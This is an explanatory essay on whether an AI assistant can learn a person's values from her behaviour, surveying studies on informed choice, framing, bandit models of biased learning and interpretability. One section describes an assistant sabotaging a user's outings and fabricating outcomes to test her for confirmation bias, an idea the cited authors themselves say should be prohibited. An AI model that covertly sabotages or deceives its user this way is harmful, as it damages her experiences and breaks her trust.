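*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) combined household purchase records with a survey of shoppers' knowledge and occupations. Pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. Households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician chose store brands 15 percentage points more often than other households with similar incomes and backgrounds that bought from the same chain in the same market and quarter.

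Using pharmacists as a reference for everyone else requires assuming that true utility is the same for informed and uninformed consumers. Under that assumption, the gap between the two groups measures how much the uninformed misjudge brands. The assumption is more plausible because the study found that, among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and thought store brands were just as safe, education and occupation made little further difference. This suggests that pharmacists differ from other shoppers mainly in their knowledge and less in their preferences.

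A serious difficulty is that a belief can change the value of the thing chosen. If trusting Bayer gives someone more relief from it, the pharmacist's choice is the wrong standard for that person, and correcting the belief could make the headache worse. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that experts differ from other people in how they make decisions as well as in the facts they know.

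Expertise in one kind of product also transfers poorly to others. Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average consumer, but working in health care did not predict buying store brands of these products. Across 241 categories of food and drink, chefs were more likely to buy the store brand in 148 and less likely in 93, and most of these differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

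This approach works best when the options are nearly identical, which leaves little room for differences in taste. An expert could help the assistant judge whether Ana should pay more for one of two similar swimming pools, but not whether she likes swimming. Lifeguards know that the shock of cold water soon passes, but people who dislike swimming rarely become lifeguards, so a lifeguard's choice to swim may reflect taste as well as knowledge.

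### The same person with better information

Comparing people's choices before and after they receive information avoids the assumption that experts share their tastes. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, asked Americans on an online platform to choose between incandescent and compact fluorescent lightbulbs at various prices. A randomly selected group then received information about running costs, and everyone chose again. At market prices, the information raised the fluorescent bulbs' share by about 12 percentage points. People had initially been willing to pay an average of $2.90 more for fluorescent bulbs than for incandescents, and the information raised that premium by $2.30.

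The choices people make after receiving the information serve as the reference. Using them this way depends on what Allcott and Taubinsky call the pure nudge assumption, that the information fully informs people, draws their full attention to energy costs, and has no other effect. They call this "perhaps the greatest weakness" of the approach. A message about running costs might replace the old bias with a new one by making people think about little else or want to please the researchers.

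A second experiment, in the shops of a large home-improvement retailer, found no statistically significant effect of information on the bulbs' market share. The results suggest that any increase was at most about 5 percentage points. Customers there may have already seen similar information, or the busy surroundings may have weakened the message. It is therefore unclear how well the online choices represent those of ordinary shoppers. In both experiments, many people still bought incandescents after learning the costs. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that poor information and inattention might justify a subsidy of about $3 but not, by themselves, a ban.

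Ana's assistant could tell her that the cold lasts a minute and the pleasure an hour, then offer the swim again. If she accepts, it might treat her new choice as the better guide to her values. But a message that described the cold at equal length might have led her to refuse, and the assistant would need a basis for deciding which message left her properly informed.

### Consistent choosers

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use as their reference people who would choose the same thing however the question is framed. The researcher does not need to know in advance who is well informed, or which presentation leads everyone to choose well. Goldin and Reck point out that neither of two default options is obviously the one under which people make no mistakes.

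In their example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. 40% allow it when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out. If researchers assign the two versions at random, and the default never leads anyone to choose the opposite option, the 40% who opt in and the 35% who opt out would choose the same way under either version. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75, or 53%, of them prefer to share their data. The researchers can calculate this even though each customer sees only one version and nobody can tell which individuals are consistent.

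The calculation doesn't cover the other 25%. If none of them want to share their data, 40% of all customers do, and if they all want to, 65% do. If some people instead react against the default, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. A single figure requires a further assumption. The simplest is that preferences are unrelated to consistency, which would put the figure at 53% of all customers.

Goldin and Reck say that this assumption is likely to fail in many applications. For example, people who care a lot about privacy may be more willing to take the trouble to opt out, which would make consistent customers unusually opposed to sharing. In data on workplace pensions, they found that the employees most affected by the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment. A researcher who relied only on consistent employees would have underestimated support for the pension.

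They suggest changing how easily people follow the default without changing what they want, perhaps by having some of them memorise a ten-digit number first. Suppose that distracted customers share their data 30% of the time when they have to opt in and 70% when they have to opt out. Then 60% of customers are consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and half of these want to share. Without the distraction, 75% of customers are consistent, and the proportion of all customers who consistently share rises from 30% to 40%. So two thirds of the customers who become consistent want to share. If we make another transfer assumption, that the customers who are still inconsistent resemble this group, then about 57% of all customers want to share their data.

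Consistency can also be a poor sign of what people want. Goldin and Reck assume that a consistent choice reflects a real preference, and they note that their method fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. The assistant could apply the method to Ana by booking half of her activities in advance and leaving her to book the rest. This would separate the activities she keeps out of inertia from those she would choose either way. But she would cancel a swim booked for her and wouldn't book one herself, because the water is equally cold in both cases. The method would count her refusal as a real preference.

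## Experiments on the person and inspection of how they decide

Changing the default does not expose Ana's dread of cold water. The assistant could instead change what happens to her after she chooses and watch how she reacts, or examine how she reaches her decisions. Either might produce evidence that years of ordinary choices, corrections, reports and comparisons would never contain.

### Learning from misperceived outings

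In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an observer can tell a biased person from an unbiased one. In their setup, the person faces a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice in which each option has a fixed but unknown probability of success. For Ana, the options could be choir practice and lake swimming, and a success would be an outing that goes well.

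She starts with beliefs about how often each activity goes well and updates them by Bayes' rule. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means she draws one possible success rate for each activity at random from her current beliefs and takes the activity with the highest draw. She mostly picks the activity she thinks is best, but occasionally tries one she knows little about.

Ana's bias affects only how she perceives the outings, and she reasons correctly from what she thinks happened. Her mistakes can last forever because she misperceives the outings she learns from, whereas in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* mistakes fade as the person gains experience. The observer sees which activities Ana picks, but not how the outings went or how she perceived them.

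The simplest bias in the study is static. Ana perceives a good outing as good with probability u and a bad one as good with probability v, whatever she expected. If an activity really goes well at rate μ, she perceives it as going well at rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose that choir practice goes well 60% of the time and swimming 40%, and that u is 0.2 and v is 0.8.

| | Choir | Swim |
|---|---|---|
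| How often it goes well for Ana | 60% | 40% |
| How often Ana thinks it went well | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44% | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56% |
| How often it goes well for an unbiased person who behaves like Ana | 44% | 56% |

Ana will come to prefer swimming, and an assistant that trusts her choices will book the activity that goes well less often.

By Theorem 4.3, Ana and the unbiased person in the bottom row produce the same distribution of choices over any number of rounds. The proof goes round by round. Both people start with the same beliefs and use the same rule, so they have the same chance of picking each activity. Whichever they pick, they have the same chance of recording a success, so their beliefs after the round also have the same distribution. If the observer initially assigns a 50% probability to Ana being biased, it will still assign 50% after a million choices.

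This is a relabelling in which the world changes along with the bias, but it does not always matter to the assistant. Since ν can be rewritten as v + (u − v)μ, a static bias reverses the ranking only if v is greater than u, meaning that Ana is more likely to call an outing good when it was bad than when it was good. If the assistant assumed that her perceptions are better than chance, it could therefore still infer the ranking, though not the rates. But this depends on u and v being the same for every activity. If she misjudged only swimming, a much milder bias could change the ranking.

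### Forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Ana now perceives every good outing correctly, but she notices fewer bad ones the more confident she is that an activity will succeed. If she expects success with probability m, she recognises a bad outing as bad with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where C is positive and p is greater than 1.

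Theorem 4.1 shows that, under certain conditions on her initial beliefs, this bias gives her a positive probability of choosing an inferior activity forever. In a simulation with four options, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became stuck on one that succeeded 50% of the time, although the best succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the biased users' average regret was 17 times that of unbiased users.

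The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. Suppose the assistant sabotages Ana's choir evenings, perhaps by sending her to the wrong hall. She starts out as confident in the choir as someone who has seen five good evenings and one bad one. After sixteen sabotaged evenings, an unbiased person would count 5 good evenings out of 22 and put the success rate at 23%. Someone who perceived all sixteen as good would count 21 out of 22 and put it at 95%. The assistant then lets Ana choose freely. If she picks the choir again, it concludes that she is biased.

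By Theorem 5.2, a long enough block of forced failures makes the two types' next choices as different as the observer likes, provided the biased person is confident enough at the start. This condition is demanding, because guaranteeing an error rate below 10% requires a bound of no more than about 1.7% on her probability of ever noticing a failure during the block, however long it lasts.

Simulations suggest that the test also works for people who notice more. The table shows how many rounds the observer needed to classify people correctly 95% of the time with each of two methods, assigning the activity every round or sabotaging it only when the person chose it. The percentages in the left column follow from the simulated bias model and an initial expectation of five successes in six.

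| Chance that a biased person notices the first failure | How the observer tests | Rounds needed | Failures imposed on an unbiased person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Assigns the activity | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 0.03% | Waits for free choices | 27.0 | 9.6 |
| 8% | Assigns the activity | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 8% | Waits for free choices | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| 11% | Assigns the activity | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 11% | Waits for free choices | Not reached in 600 | – |

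For the people in the top two rows, the theorem guarantees success only after 260 assigned rounds, so the guarantee is very conservative. Unbiased people soon abandon the activity, so waiting for free choices spares them some failures, but this approach stops working as the bias weakens.

Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to, with counter-evidence they can verify. Ana's assistant could show her an accurate log of how her choir evenings went, but the theorem does not cover that test.

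### When forced failures reveal nothing

Forced failures sometimes cannot reveal a static bias. Suppose Ana always recognises a bad outing but remembers half of the good ones as bad, so u is 0.5 and v is 0. She and an unbiased person whose outings go well half as often as Ana's would both record every forced failure as a bad outing. Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can distinguish them. Forced successes could, because the unbiased person would record all of them as good and Ana only half, but the study does not consider such interventions.

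If v is above zero, a biased person perceives some forced failures as successes, so the two types no longer behave identically. In the earlier example, Ana would think that 80% of the sabotaged choir evenings had gone well. A long block would raise her estimate for the choir from about 44% towards 80%, above her 56% for swimming, and she would start choosing the choir, whereas the unbiased person would stop going. For v above zero, Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how well forced failures separate the types, and they leave open which interventions can identify a static bias.

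The study also leaves open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening. Its impossibility result covers static bias, while its positive result covers confirmation bias, so it does not prove that intervention can solve a problem that observation alone cannot.

### What the test takes for granted

The observer in Theorem 5.2 decides between two types of person, and everything else about the person is assumed in advance. Each assumption rules out another explanation for why Ana might return to the choir after sixteen bad evenings.

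The two types must have the same beliefs when the block begins. If Ana had instead seen 500 good evenings and 100 bad ones, she would start with the same expectation of 83%, but even without any bias her estimate would still be 81% after sixteen failures. She would keep going, and anyone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that she is biased.

The form of the bias also matters. Ana may return because a friend sings in the choir, because Thursday is choir night, or because she thinks dropping out would let the others down. Biechy and colleagues say their model omits habits, strategic behaviour and changing goals, among other things. The assistant may therefore score an evening as a failure even though Ana got what she went for.

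Thompson sampling also assumes that Ana picks the activity with the highest draw because she wants outings to go well. Someone who wanted them to go badly, but always picked the activity with the highest draw by mistake, would make the same choices as Ana before, during and after the forced failures. The experiment therefore can't distinguish her from Ana, and only the model's assumption rules her out.

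Even if all these assumptions are true, the test identifies only Ana's type. The assistant learns that her loyalty to the choir is poor evidence of how well her evenings there go, but not how well they actually go. It would need further evidence to learn that, such as an independent record of the evenings.

### Tests with a language model

Biechy and colleagues checked the static result with simulated choices from 10,000 people of each type. Standard classifiers were right about 50% of the time, including when u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, values that reverse the ranking. The theorem already proves that the choices have identical distributions, so these results mainly confirm that the simulations work.

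Qwen3-4B, a small language model, then served as the observer. Its accuracy was between 48.8% and 50.7% when it saw only choices. When it also saw a log of forced failures, its accuracy levelled off at 68% if it assigned the activity and 55% if it waited for free choices. Its confidence scores were more informative than its verdicts, because it ranked people fairly well but chose a poor cutoff between biased and unbiased. At best, it gave a randomly chosen biased person a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 92% of the time.

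In another test, the model played the user. The researchers gave it a history of successes and failures, showed it a new failure and asked it to report the outcome. It reported 35% of failures as successes when it expected success 83% of the time, and fewer at other levels of expectation. It reported all real successes correctly. Biechy and colleagues see this as closely matching their definition of confirmation bias, but the numerical fit is weak. With the parameters they estimated, their formula predicts about 12% rather than 35%. The model also reported most failures correctly, whereas Theorem 5.2 is about people who almost never notice a failure. None of the tests involved human users.

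### Why experiments do not escape the theorem

Experiments can reveal much that a record of past behaviour does not. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, even if the agent acts on a model of the world. An observer who creates the new environment can watch what the agent does there instead of having to predict it.

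But the policy that Armstrong and Mindermann gave their learner already contains the result of every such experiment. They say explicitly that it covers situations of manipulation and coercion. It therefore includes what Ana would choose after sixteen sabotaged choir evenings, so Theorem 1 still applies.

To escape the no-free-lunch theorem, the assistant needs evidence that the policy does not contain. How Ana makes her choices is such evidence, since two people could behave identically in every situation and still use different decision processes.

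### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house of kings and tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards that her opponent Bob could hold, only the pair of remaining tens would beat her. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both fit her call.

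| | Alice wants money | Alice wants to please Bob |
|---|---|---|
| What she bases her estimate on | The cards | Bob's confidence |
| Her estimated chance of winning | Well above half | Below half |
| Her rule | Call if the chance is above half | Call if the chance is below half |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

*Figuring out what Alice wants*, an online essay on the example, argues that further observation can distinguish the two motives only if Alice is psychologically like other people. We could observe how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after catching sight of his cards. But one can also describe an Alice who wants to please Bob and yet acts in every situation as a money-lover would. The essay calls this Alice "non-human" because she doesn't fit anyone's idea of a human being.

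Suppose Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. In one version, a function takes her cards and the cards on the table and stores its result in a variable named "P_win", and Alice calls if the value is above 0.5. In the other, a function takes Bob's behaviour and stores its result under the same name, and Alice calls if the value is below 0.5. We seem to be able to tell what she wants from the code, even though we can't tell from her action.

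*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* explains why inspecting how a person decides is different from adding another channel of evidence. Privileged statements, such as what people say when relaxed and speaking in confidence, are still outputs, and so are signs of regret or surprise. Two programs with identical outputs would therefore match on all of these, but someone with direct access to the internal model can tell them apart.

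### What the variables mean

Armstrong and Mindermann's caveat about the meaning of internal variables applies here. Suppose the version based on Bob's behaviour produces 0.1 when he looks confident. If 0.1 is Alice's chance of winning, she calls because she expects to lose, which means she wants to please him. But she may think Bob looks confident when he is bluffing, in which case 0.1 could be *his* chance of winning. She would then be calling because she expects to win, which would mean she wants the money. The code and the number are the same in both cases, and only the variable's name differs.

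*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* describes evidence that could support one reading. If Bob turns out to have a strong hand, the number produced in response to his behaviour should move in the right direction for the next time he behaves that way. If the function also takes Alice's own cards as input, the number should rise when her cards are better. The essay argues that when a program's internal structure is rich and well connected to the world, only a few readings of it make sense.

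This is an advantage over behaviour alone, because anyone can check Bob's cards after the hand. But the evidence supports the natural reading only if Alice's estimates improve with experience. In one of the essay's examples, she plays a word game in which she has to guess which word her teammate has in mind. Her model of his associations is wrong, and every round of learning makes it worse. On its own, the model might be better described as a negative of his associations. The essay suggests that we could still say she was trying to understand him if the faulty part belonged to a larger model that she used whenever she saw him or thought about him.

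Values are harder to find than beliefs, because there is no equivalent of turning over the cards. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* who defends the approach proposes looking for people's mental models of situations and the labels of "better" or "worse" they attach to outcomes in them. The proposal includes the explicit normative assumption that these labels correspond to what the person really prefers.

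Another commenter objects that somebody must still decide which models and labels count as the person's own. For example, when Ana imagines how much her sister would enjoy the opera, her brain may represent the opera as good, but that judgement belongs to her model of her sister. The commenter also doubts that neuroscience could supply the necessary measurements within ten years, but says this approach to value learning seems the most promising.

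### Evidence from artificial neural networks

Researchers can record every internal state of an artificial neural network, which makes it a good test of how much complete access reveals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, and an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each part as a sequence of logical steps. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow these down to one.

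These counts already exclude reversals, because Méloux and colleagues counted two readings as one if they differed only by swapping 0 and 1. By convention, they assigned 1 to the larger range of activity. This was sensible for their purpose because swapping the labels does not change what the network computes. But if 0 stood for "Ana dislikes this" and 1 for "Ana likes this", what the assistant booked would depend on the convention.

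Their other experiments partly support the idea that richer systems allow fewer interpretations. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer interpretations than networks trained on one, although the decline levelled off after four tasks. But larger networks had many more. In one approach, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

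*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that assumptions are also needed when researchers change a network's internal states and check whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. To run this test, researchers need a map from the network's activity to the explanation's variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, for any algorithm and any network that produces the same outputs, there is a map that makes the algorithm fit the network, even when researchers swap in internal states from other inputs. In practice, they found maps that made an algorithm for a simple grammatical task perfectly fit language models with random, untrained weights, although those models could not do the task.

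Restricting the maps to simple ones, such as linear functions, makes the test meaningful again. But this assumes that the network stores information in that simple form, and there is evidence that some networks do not always store it that way. The proof also shows only that a suitable map exists. Such a contrived map might fail on new inputs, so testing maps on new inputs can rule out many bad explanations. These studies used small artificial networks, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to brains, which are much richer and much harder to record.

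### Relabelling the experiments and the scans

The assistant can now test whether Ana is too tired for the opera or a snob about it. It clears her Saturday, lets her sleep late and offers her a ticket. She refuses. Tiredness could still explain her refusal, but only if it is a kind that a free day doesn't relieve.

Suppose a brain scan shows a certain pattern of activity when Ana thinks about most of the things she seeks out, but not when she imagines the opera. If the pattern indicates liking, snobbery is a much better explanation. If the assistant already knew that the pattern indicated liking, the scan would be a trusted reference channel.

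Both kinds of evidence rule out some bias models. A bias model now has to predict what Ana does after a free day and which pattern appears in her brain, as well as everything in the four original channels. Many models that fitted the old record fail to do this, and most of those were already implausible.

Relabelling still works, because it can adjust this larger bias model as it adjusted the original ones. With all the signs reversed, Ana values the opera and avoids what she values, even when she is rested. The pattern in her brain then marks dislike, so it appears when she thinks about the things she seeks out but not when she imagines the opera. To reject this account, the assistant has to assume that people tend to seek what they value, or that the pattern means liking. Both accounts would predict the results of further experiments and sharper scans equally well.

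## Whether the added assumptions are facts or value judgements

Data cannot test the assumption that people tend to seek what they value, even though it sounds like something a psychologist could have discovered. The other assumptions that have helped the assistant sound like that too, and data can partly test some of them.

### What data can test

| Assumption | What could count against it | What would go unnoticed |
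|---|---|---|
| The channels' errors are independent | With four channels, products of agreements that differ by more than chance; with three, only an impossible result such as an accuracy above 100% | All the channels following something else, such as friends' approval |
| A bias measured on some activities is the same on the rest | Channels that disagree more about one group of activities than another, or trusted verdicts on a random sample | A change that affects every channel alike where the assistant has no trusted verdict |
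| A reference is right on average | Another reference that the assistant trusts more | Politeness that adds two points to every rating |
| Ana's choices are right more often than not | Nothing | Total reversal |

The bottom row follows from a short argument. Suppose the assistant lists every combination of values and bias models that it considers possible, including the total reversal of each. A combination and its reversal predict the same data. Leaving aside exact ties, Ana's choices are right about most activities under one and wrong about most under the other, so the assumption removes one combination from each pair. The shorter list can still explain any data the full list could, so no observation can count against the assumption.

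An untestable claim can still be factual. *Learning values, or defining them?* contrasts two questions that nobody can settle by observation. The first is whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody ever finds out. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. Everyone knows what happened, but the answer depends on whether winning means getting the official verdict or scoring more goals within the rules. The question of what Ana values could have a factual answer, like the first question, or it could depend on a choice of definition, like the second.

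### Ana chooses television and praises reading

Suppose that on 30 free evenings, Ana chooses television 26 times and a novel four times. When the assistant asks, she says that she values reading and that television is a waste of time. Perhaps she does value reading but is too tired after work to start a chapter, so her choices don't reflect her values. Or perhaps she enjoys television but thinks clever people shouldn't, so her reports are inaccurate.

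Assuming that both channels do better than chance is not enough to choose between these explanations, because either channel can be wrong about television and reading and still be right about most of the other ninety-eight activities. The assistant needs a further assumption about which channel to trust in this case.

A rule against manipulating Ana does not let the machine avoid the question. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret under that function. A television that automatically starts the next episode may therefore override Ana's values if she values reading, while hiding the remote control may do so if she values television.

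### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can conclude what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Behaviour is the "is", and the reward function R is the "ought". R can be seen as an "ought" because the assistant will use it as its standard for a good week, and because calling Ana's television evenings a mistake already judges them by a standard. This holds even though the sentence "Ana wants to read" describes Ana and doesn't tell anybody what to do.

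People make such judgements all the time, and *Is my result wrong?* gives Armstrong's explanation of how. He supposes that everyone has an empathy module, E, which estimates what other people want, and a prediction module, which uses that estimate to predict what they will do. Evolution has given everybody much the same modules. If h is the history of Ana's behaviour and ȟ is the same history as she experienced it from the inside, then

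E_sister(h) ≈ E_friend(h) ≈ E_Ana(ȟ).

Ana's sister and friend therefore agree about what she wants, she tells them they are right, and their predictions come true. Armstrong argues that the theorem and this everyday confidence are both correct, because the confidence rests on assumptions that people share. A learner without the module could watch the same thirty evenings and have no reason to reach the same estimate. He offers the modules as an interpretation, without experiments to support them. Even if he is right, the modules explain why people agree without showing that what they agree on is true.

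The modules also differ somewhat between people and cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, who found that, in explaining the same behaviour, Americans typically pointed to the person's character while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. An observer who looks to character may conclude that Ana likes television, and one who looks to circumstances may blame her job. Asking Ana to judge for herself adds further variation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

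*Normative assumptions* suggests that rationality is mainly a theory of what should not matter. It describes three versions of a hypothetical experiment in which something changes the price people will pay for a product. In the first, they have heard a random number. In the second, the seller has insulted or complimented them. In the third, the insult or compliment and their decision will also be broadcast to the world. The paper calls the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the broadcast perfectly rational, and places the private insult or compliment in between. Similarly, most people would call it a bias if Ana watched television because the remote was nearer than her book, but would probably say she values the company if she watched because her sister was on the sofa.

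Programmers make the same kind of judgement when they correct a system. *Is my result wrong?* gives the example of a detector for clickbait, meaning articles that people are likely to click on but would not want to read. The programmers choose the training examples and adjust the system until its output looks reasonable, so they build in their own sense of what readers want. Armstrong does not object to this where people's judgements agree, but he expects such systems to generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations. An engineer who treated the assistant's filling Ana's week with television as a bug would be making a judgement about Ana.

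### How few assumptions might be enough

Armstrong has written that he feels value learning probably needs only a few assumptions, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could adopt the assumptions that people already make about one another.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario that sets out what would have to be true for this to work. People label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias, and add a few general statements, such as that humans are at least weakly rational. These give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, because it can distinguish accurate passages from exaggerated or false ones. Without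 the labels, the machine would treat a psychology paper as just another piece of behaviour and learn only that somebody wrote it.

In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. He argues that anchoring has nearly the same formal structure as a matter of taste, and resembles a preference more than it resembles some other biases. Suppose the assistant learns from a label that Ana is making a mistake when she refuses to swim because the first minute is cold. It could then treat her avoiding the effort of a novel's first pages as the same mistake or as a sign that she values rest, because the label is consistent with both conclusions.

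Whether the added assumptions are few also depends on how one counts them. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine with a good grasp of human concepts might need only one instruction, to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. That single assumption includes thousands of judgements by psychologists about what counts as a bias. When a commenter asked whether this approach would lead to the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, although it might come much closer than other approaches and might be possible to refine.

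In a comment on *Learning human preferences*, Sammy Martin suggests learning from both what people do and what they approve of, since the two seem to have different biases. Whatever the two have in common would be evidence of preferences and beliefs, and differences between them would be evidence of bias. He accepts that the machine would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, but thinks it might need much less, and that how much less is an empirical question.

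This seems reasonable for most of Ana's activities, but for television and reading the comparison shows only that at least one channel is biased, not which one. Martin adds that approval is typically less biased than action, or at least differently biased. If approval is less biased, that would favour reading, but this assumption makes approval a trusted reference, while assuming only that it is differently biased doesn't settle which channel is biased.

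### Whether obvious constraints are enough

Other commenters think Armstrong makes the problem sound harder than it is. The one who thought a few obvious constraints would be enough said that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to reject any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed or did not care whether he was. Armstrong replied that a great many other reward functions would remain. The commenter answered that each such test removes large numbers of harmful candidates, so the proportion of harmful ones among the rest must fall.

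Ana's example suggests that each of them is partly right. Suppose the only constraint is that her choices are right about more than half of the hundred activities. This excludes total reversal but leaves about 5.8 × 10^29 patterns. An assistant that followed her choices would lose one point for each wrong sign, so it could still lose 49 points, barely fewer than the 50 it would expect to lose by tossing coins. If her choices contain at most ten errors, as assumed earlier, many patterns still remain, but the assistant can lose at most ten points. It can therefore serve her well without identifying R, but only if the constraint is much stronger than "better than chance". Whether ten is the right limit cannot be determined from her choices alone.

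The commenter also sketched a complete method, which would score each pair of planner and reward function on how well the pair predicts behaviour, how well the reward function alone favours the actions people took over those they did not, and how simple each part is. This scoring counts against a reversed Ana, who would dislike most of what she does. It also favours concluding that she values television, because she chose it on 26 evenings. The method therefore decides between her choices and her reports by assuming that agreement with her choices should earn points, which is the assumption in dispute.

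A commenter also objected to the phrase "true decomposition", arguing that unless somebody built Ana out of a planner and a reward function, no way of dividing her is true, and some are only more useful than others. Armstrong (2019) takes a similar view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, writing that an agent's preferences are an interpretation somebody chooses for a purpose, rather than a fact about the agent. He compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one treats an object as a rational agent in order to predict it. But a description that helps predict someone may be a poor guide to what would help them. "Ana wants television and acts on it" predicts her evenings well enough for an assistant that only has to predict them.

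In that essay, Armstrong answers a forum user called Veedrac, who argued that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person pursuing good outcomes competently from one pursuing bad outcomes with reversed competence. Armstrong replies that people find the first description easier because they have the empathy module. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of thunder than electromagnetism only to someone who already has the machinery for understanding anger. His reply is strong if both descriptions apply to the same body and brain, because there is then no physical difference that could make one simpler than the other.

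A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* objected that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files, since a physicist could predict every transistor without mentioning them. Files are a useful approximate description, and so are values. The commenter proposed defining files roughly as what appears when one clicks on the file viewer, and values roughly as what people's actions serve better than most possible actions would. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the theorem that people have no values. But it adds a definition to the physics, and the definition of values plays much the same role as the assumption that choices do better than chance. It also doesn't settle the television case, because Ana's actions could serve her values better than most alternatives even if she ought to read more.

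### Learning the assumptions from people

If people share the assumptions that a machine needs, the machine could perhaps learn them by studying how people judge one another. A participant in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that this is no easier than the original problem. The theorem applies to how Ana's sister infers preferences just as it applies to Ana's preferences. When the sister says, "She'd really rather be reading," the machine has to decide whether the remark reflects the sister's best judgement, her tact or her own love of books.

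Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but did not think either problem was insoluble. He hoped to find both by examining people's mental models, which requires assumptions about what those models mean. He also argued that the assumptions would be more useful than Ana's preferences, because they would help a machine interpret everyone, not only Ana. The objector accepted that this could reduce the total work but did not think it made the problem conceptually easier.

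Another objection in the discussion was that people's judgements of one another can be wrong by their own standards. Ana's sister might now think Ana loves reading, but change her mind after hearing more about Ana's evenings. A machine that copied the sister's present way of judging would repeat her mistake, unless it also had information about how her judgement was limited.

### Values as what a person would endorse

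One could define Ana's values as what she would endorse under stated conditions, such as after a month of reflection with all the relevant information, instead of looking for a hidden R. One participant in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* offers such a definition, but only as a rough one that sometimes works. On this constitutive view, what Ana would say under those conditions is right by definition, just as a referee's verdict on who won a match is if winning means getting the official result.

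The definition rules out total reversal without needing a separate assumption, because reversed values would contradict what she would endorse. The remaining question, what she would say, is empirical. If she would still favour reading over television after the month, her 26 evenings of television were mistakes, however consistent they were.

But somebody has to specify the conditions. Ana might endorse reading after a month in a quiet cottage and television after a month of night shifts. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their values, so there is little reason to expect all reasonable conditions to give the same answer. Choosing among them is a value judgement. Ana also hasn't had her month of reflection, so what she says today is only evidence of what she would say after it, and the assistant needs a bias model to interpret that evidence. The participant who suggested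 the definition also pointed out that people cannot use it while they are reflecting, so Ana cannot work out whether she values reading by asking what she would conclude.

A poor choice of conditions can do harm. In *Learning known information when the information is not*, an AI asks a person what he really wants. He says money, and when it asks whether he is sure, he says yes. An AI that treated this as settled would maximise his money. One that inferred his values from many answers would ask whether he would still want money if he could buy nothing with it and everyone despised him. Similarly, the assistant could ask Ana whether she would still want to read a novel if nobody ever found out she had read it.

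*Learning values, or defining them?* recommends asking whether a procedure is a good definition of human values, instead of assuming that it estimates a true R that nobody has defined. Asking this makes it easier to notice when a procedure is going wrong, but it does not supply a standard for a good definition, and any such standard would depend on what people care about.

There is also a case that people discover their values. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* notes that people commonly say they wanted something until they tried it, or that they pursued a goal for years and now think it was only a social script. On this account, people have an internal map of their values and revise it when they get new evidence. Ana might read every evening for a month, find it dull and conclude that she had only liked the idea of being a reader. The essay proposes that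 reward links "is" and "ought".

That proposal explains why people talk about being wrong about themselves, which is hard to explain if their present endorsement is treated as final. But it relies on treating reward as evidence of value. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* calls this kind of rule for getting from observations to preferences a bridging law. The essay's example is that a person knows her true reward function and is noisily rational. We may infer that Ana prefers television if we use her enjoyment during the evening as the evidence, but reading if we use her satisfaction the next morning.

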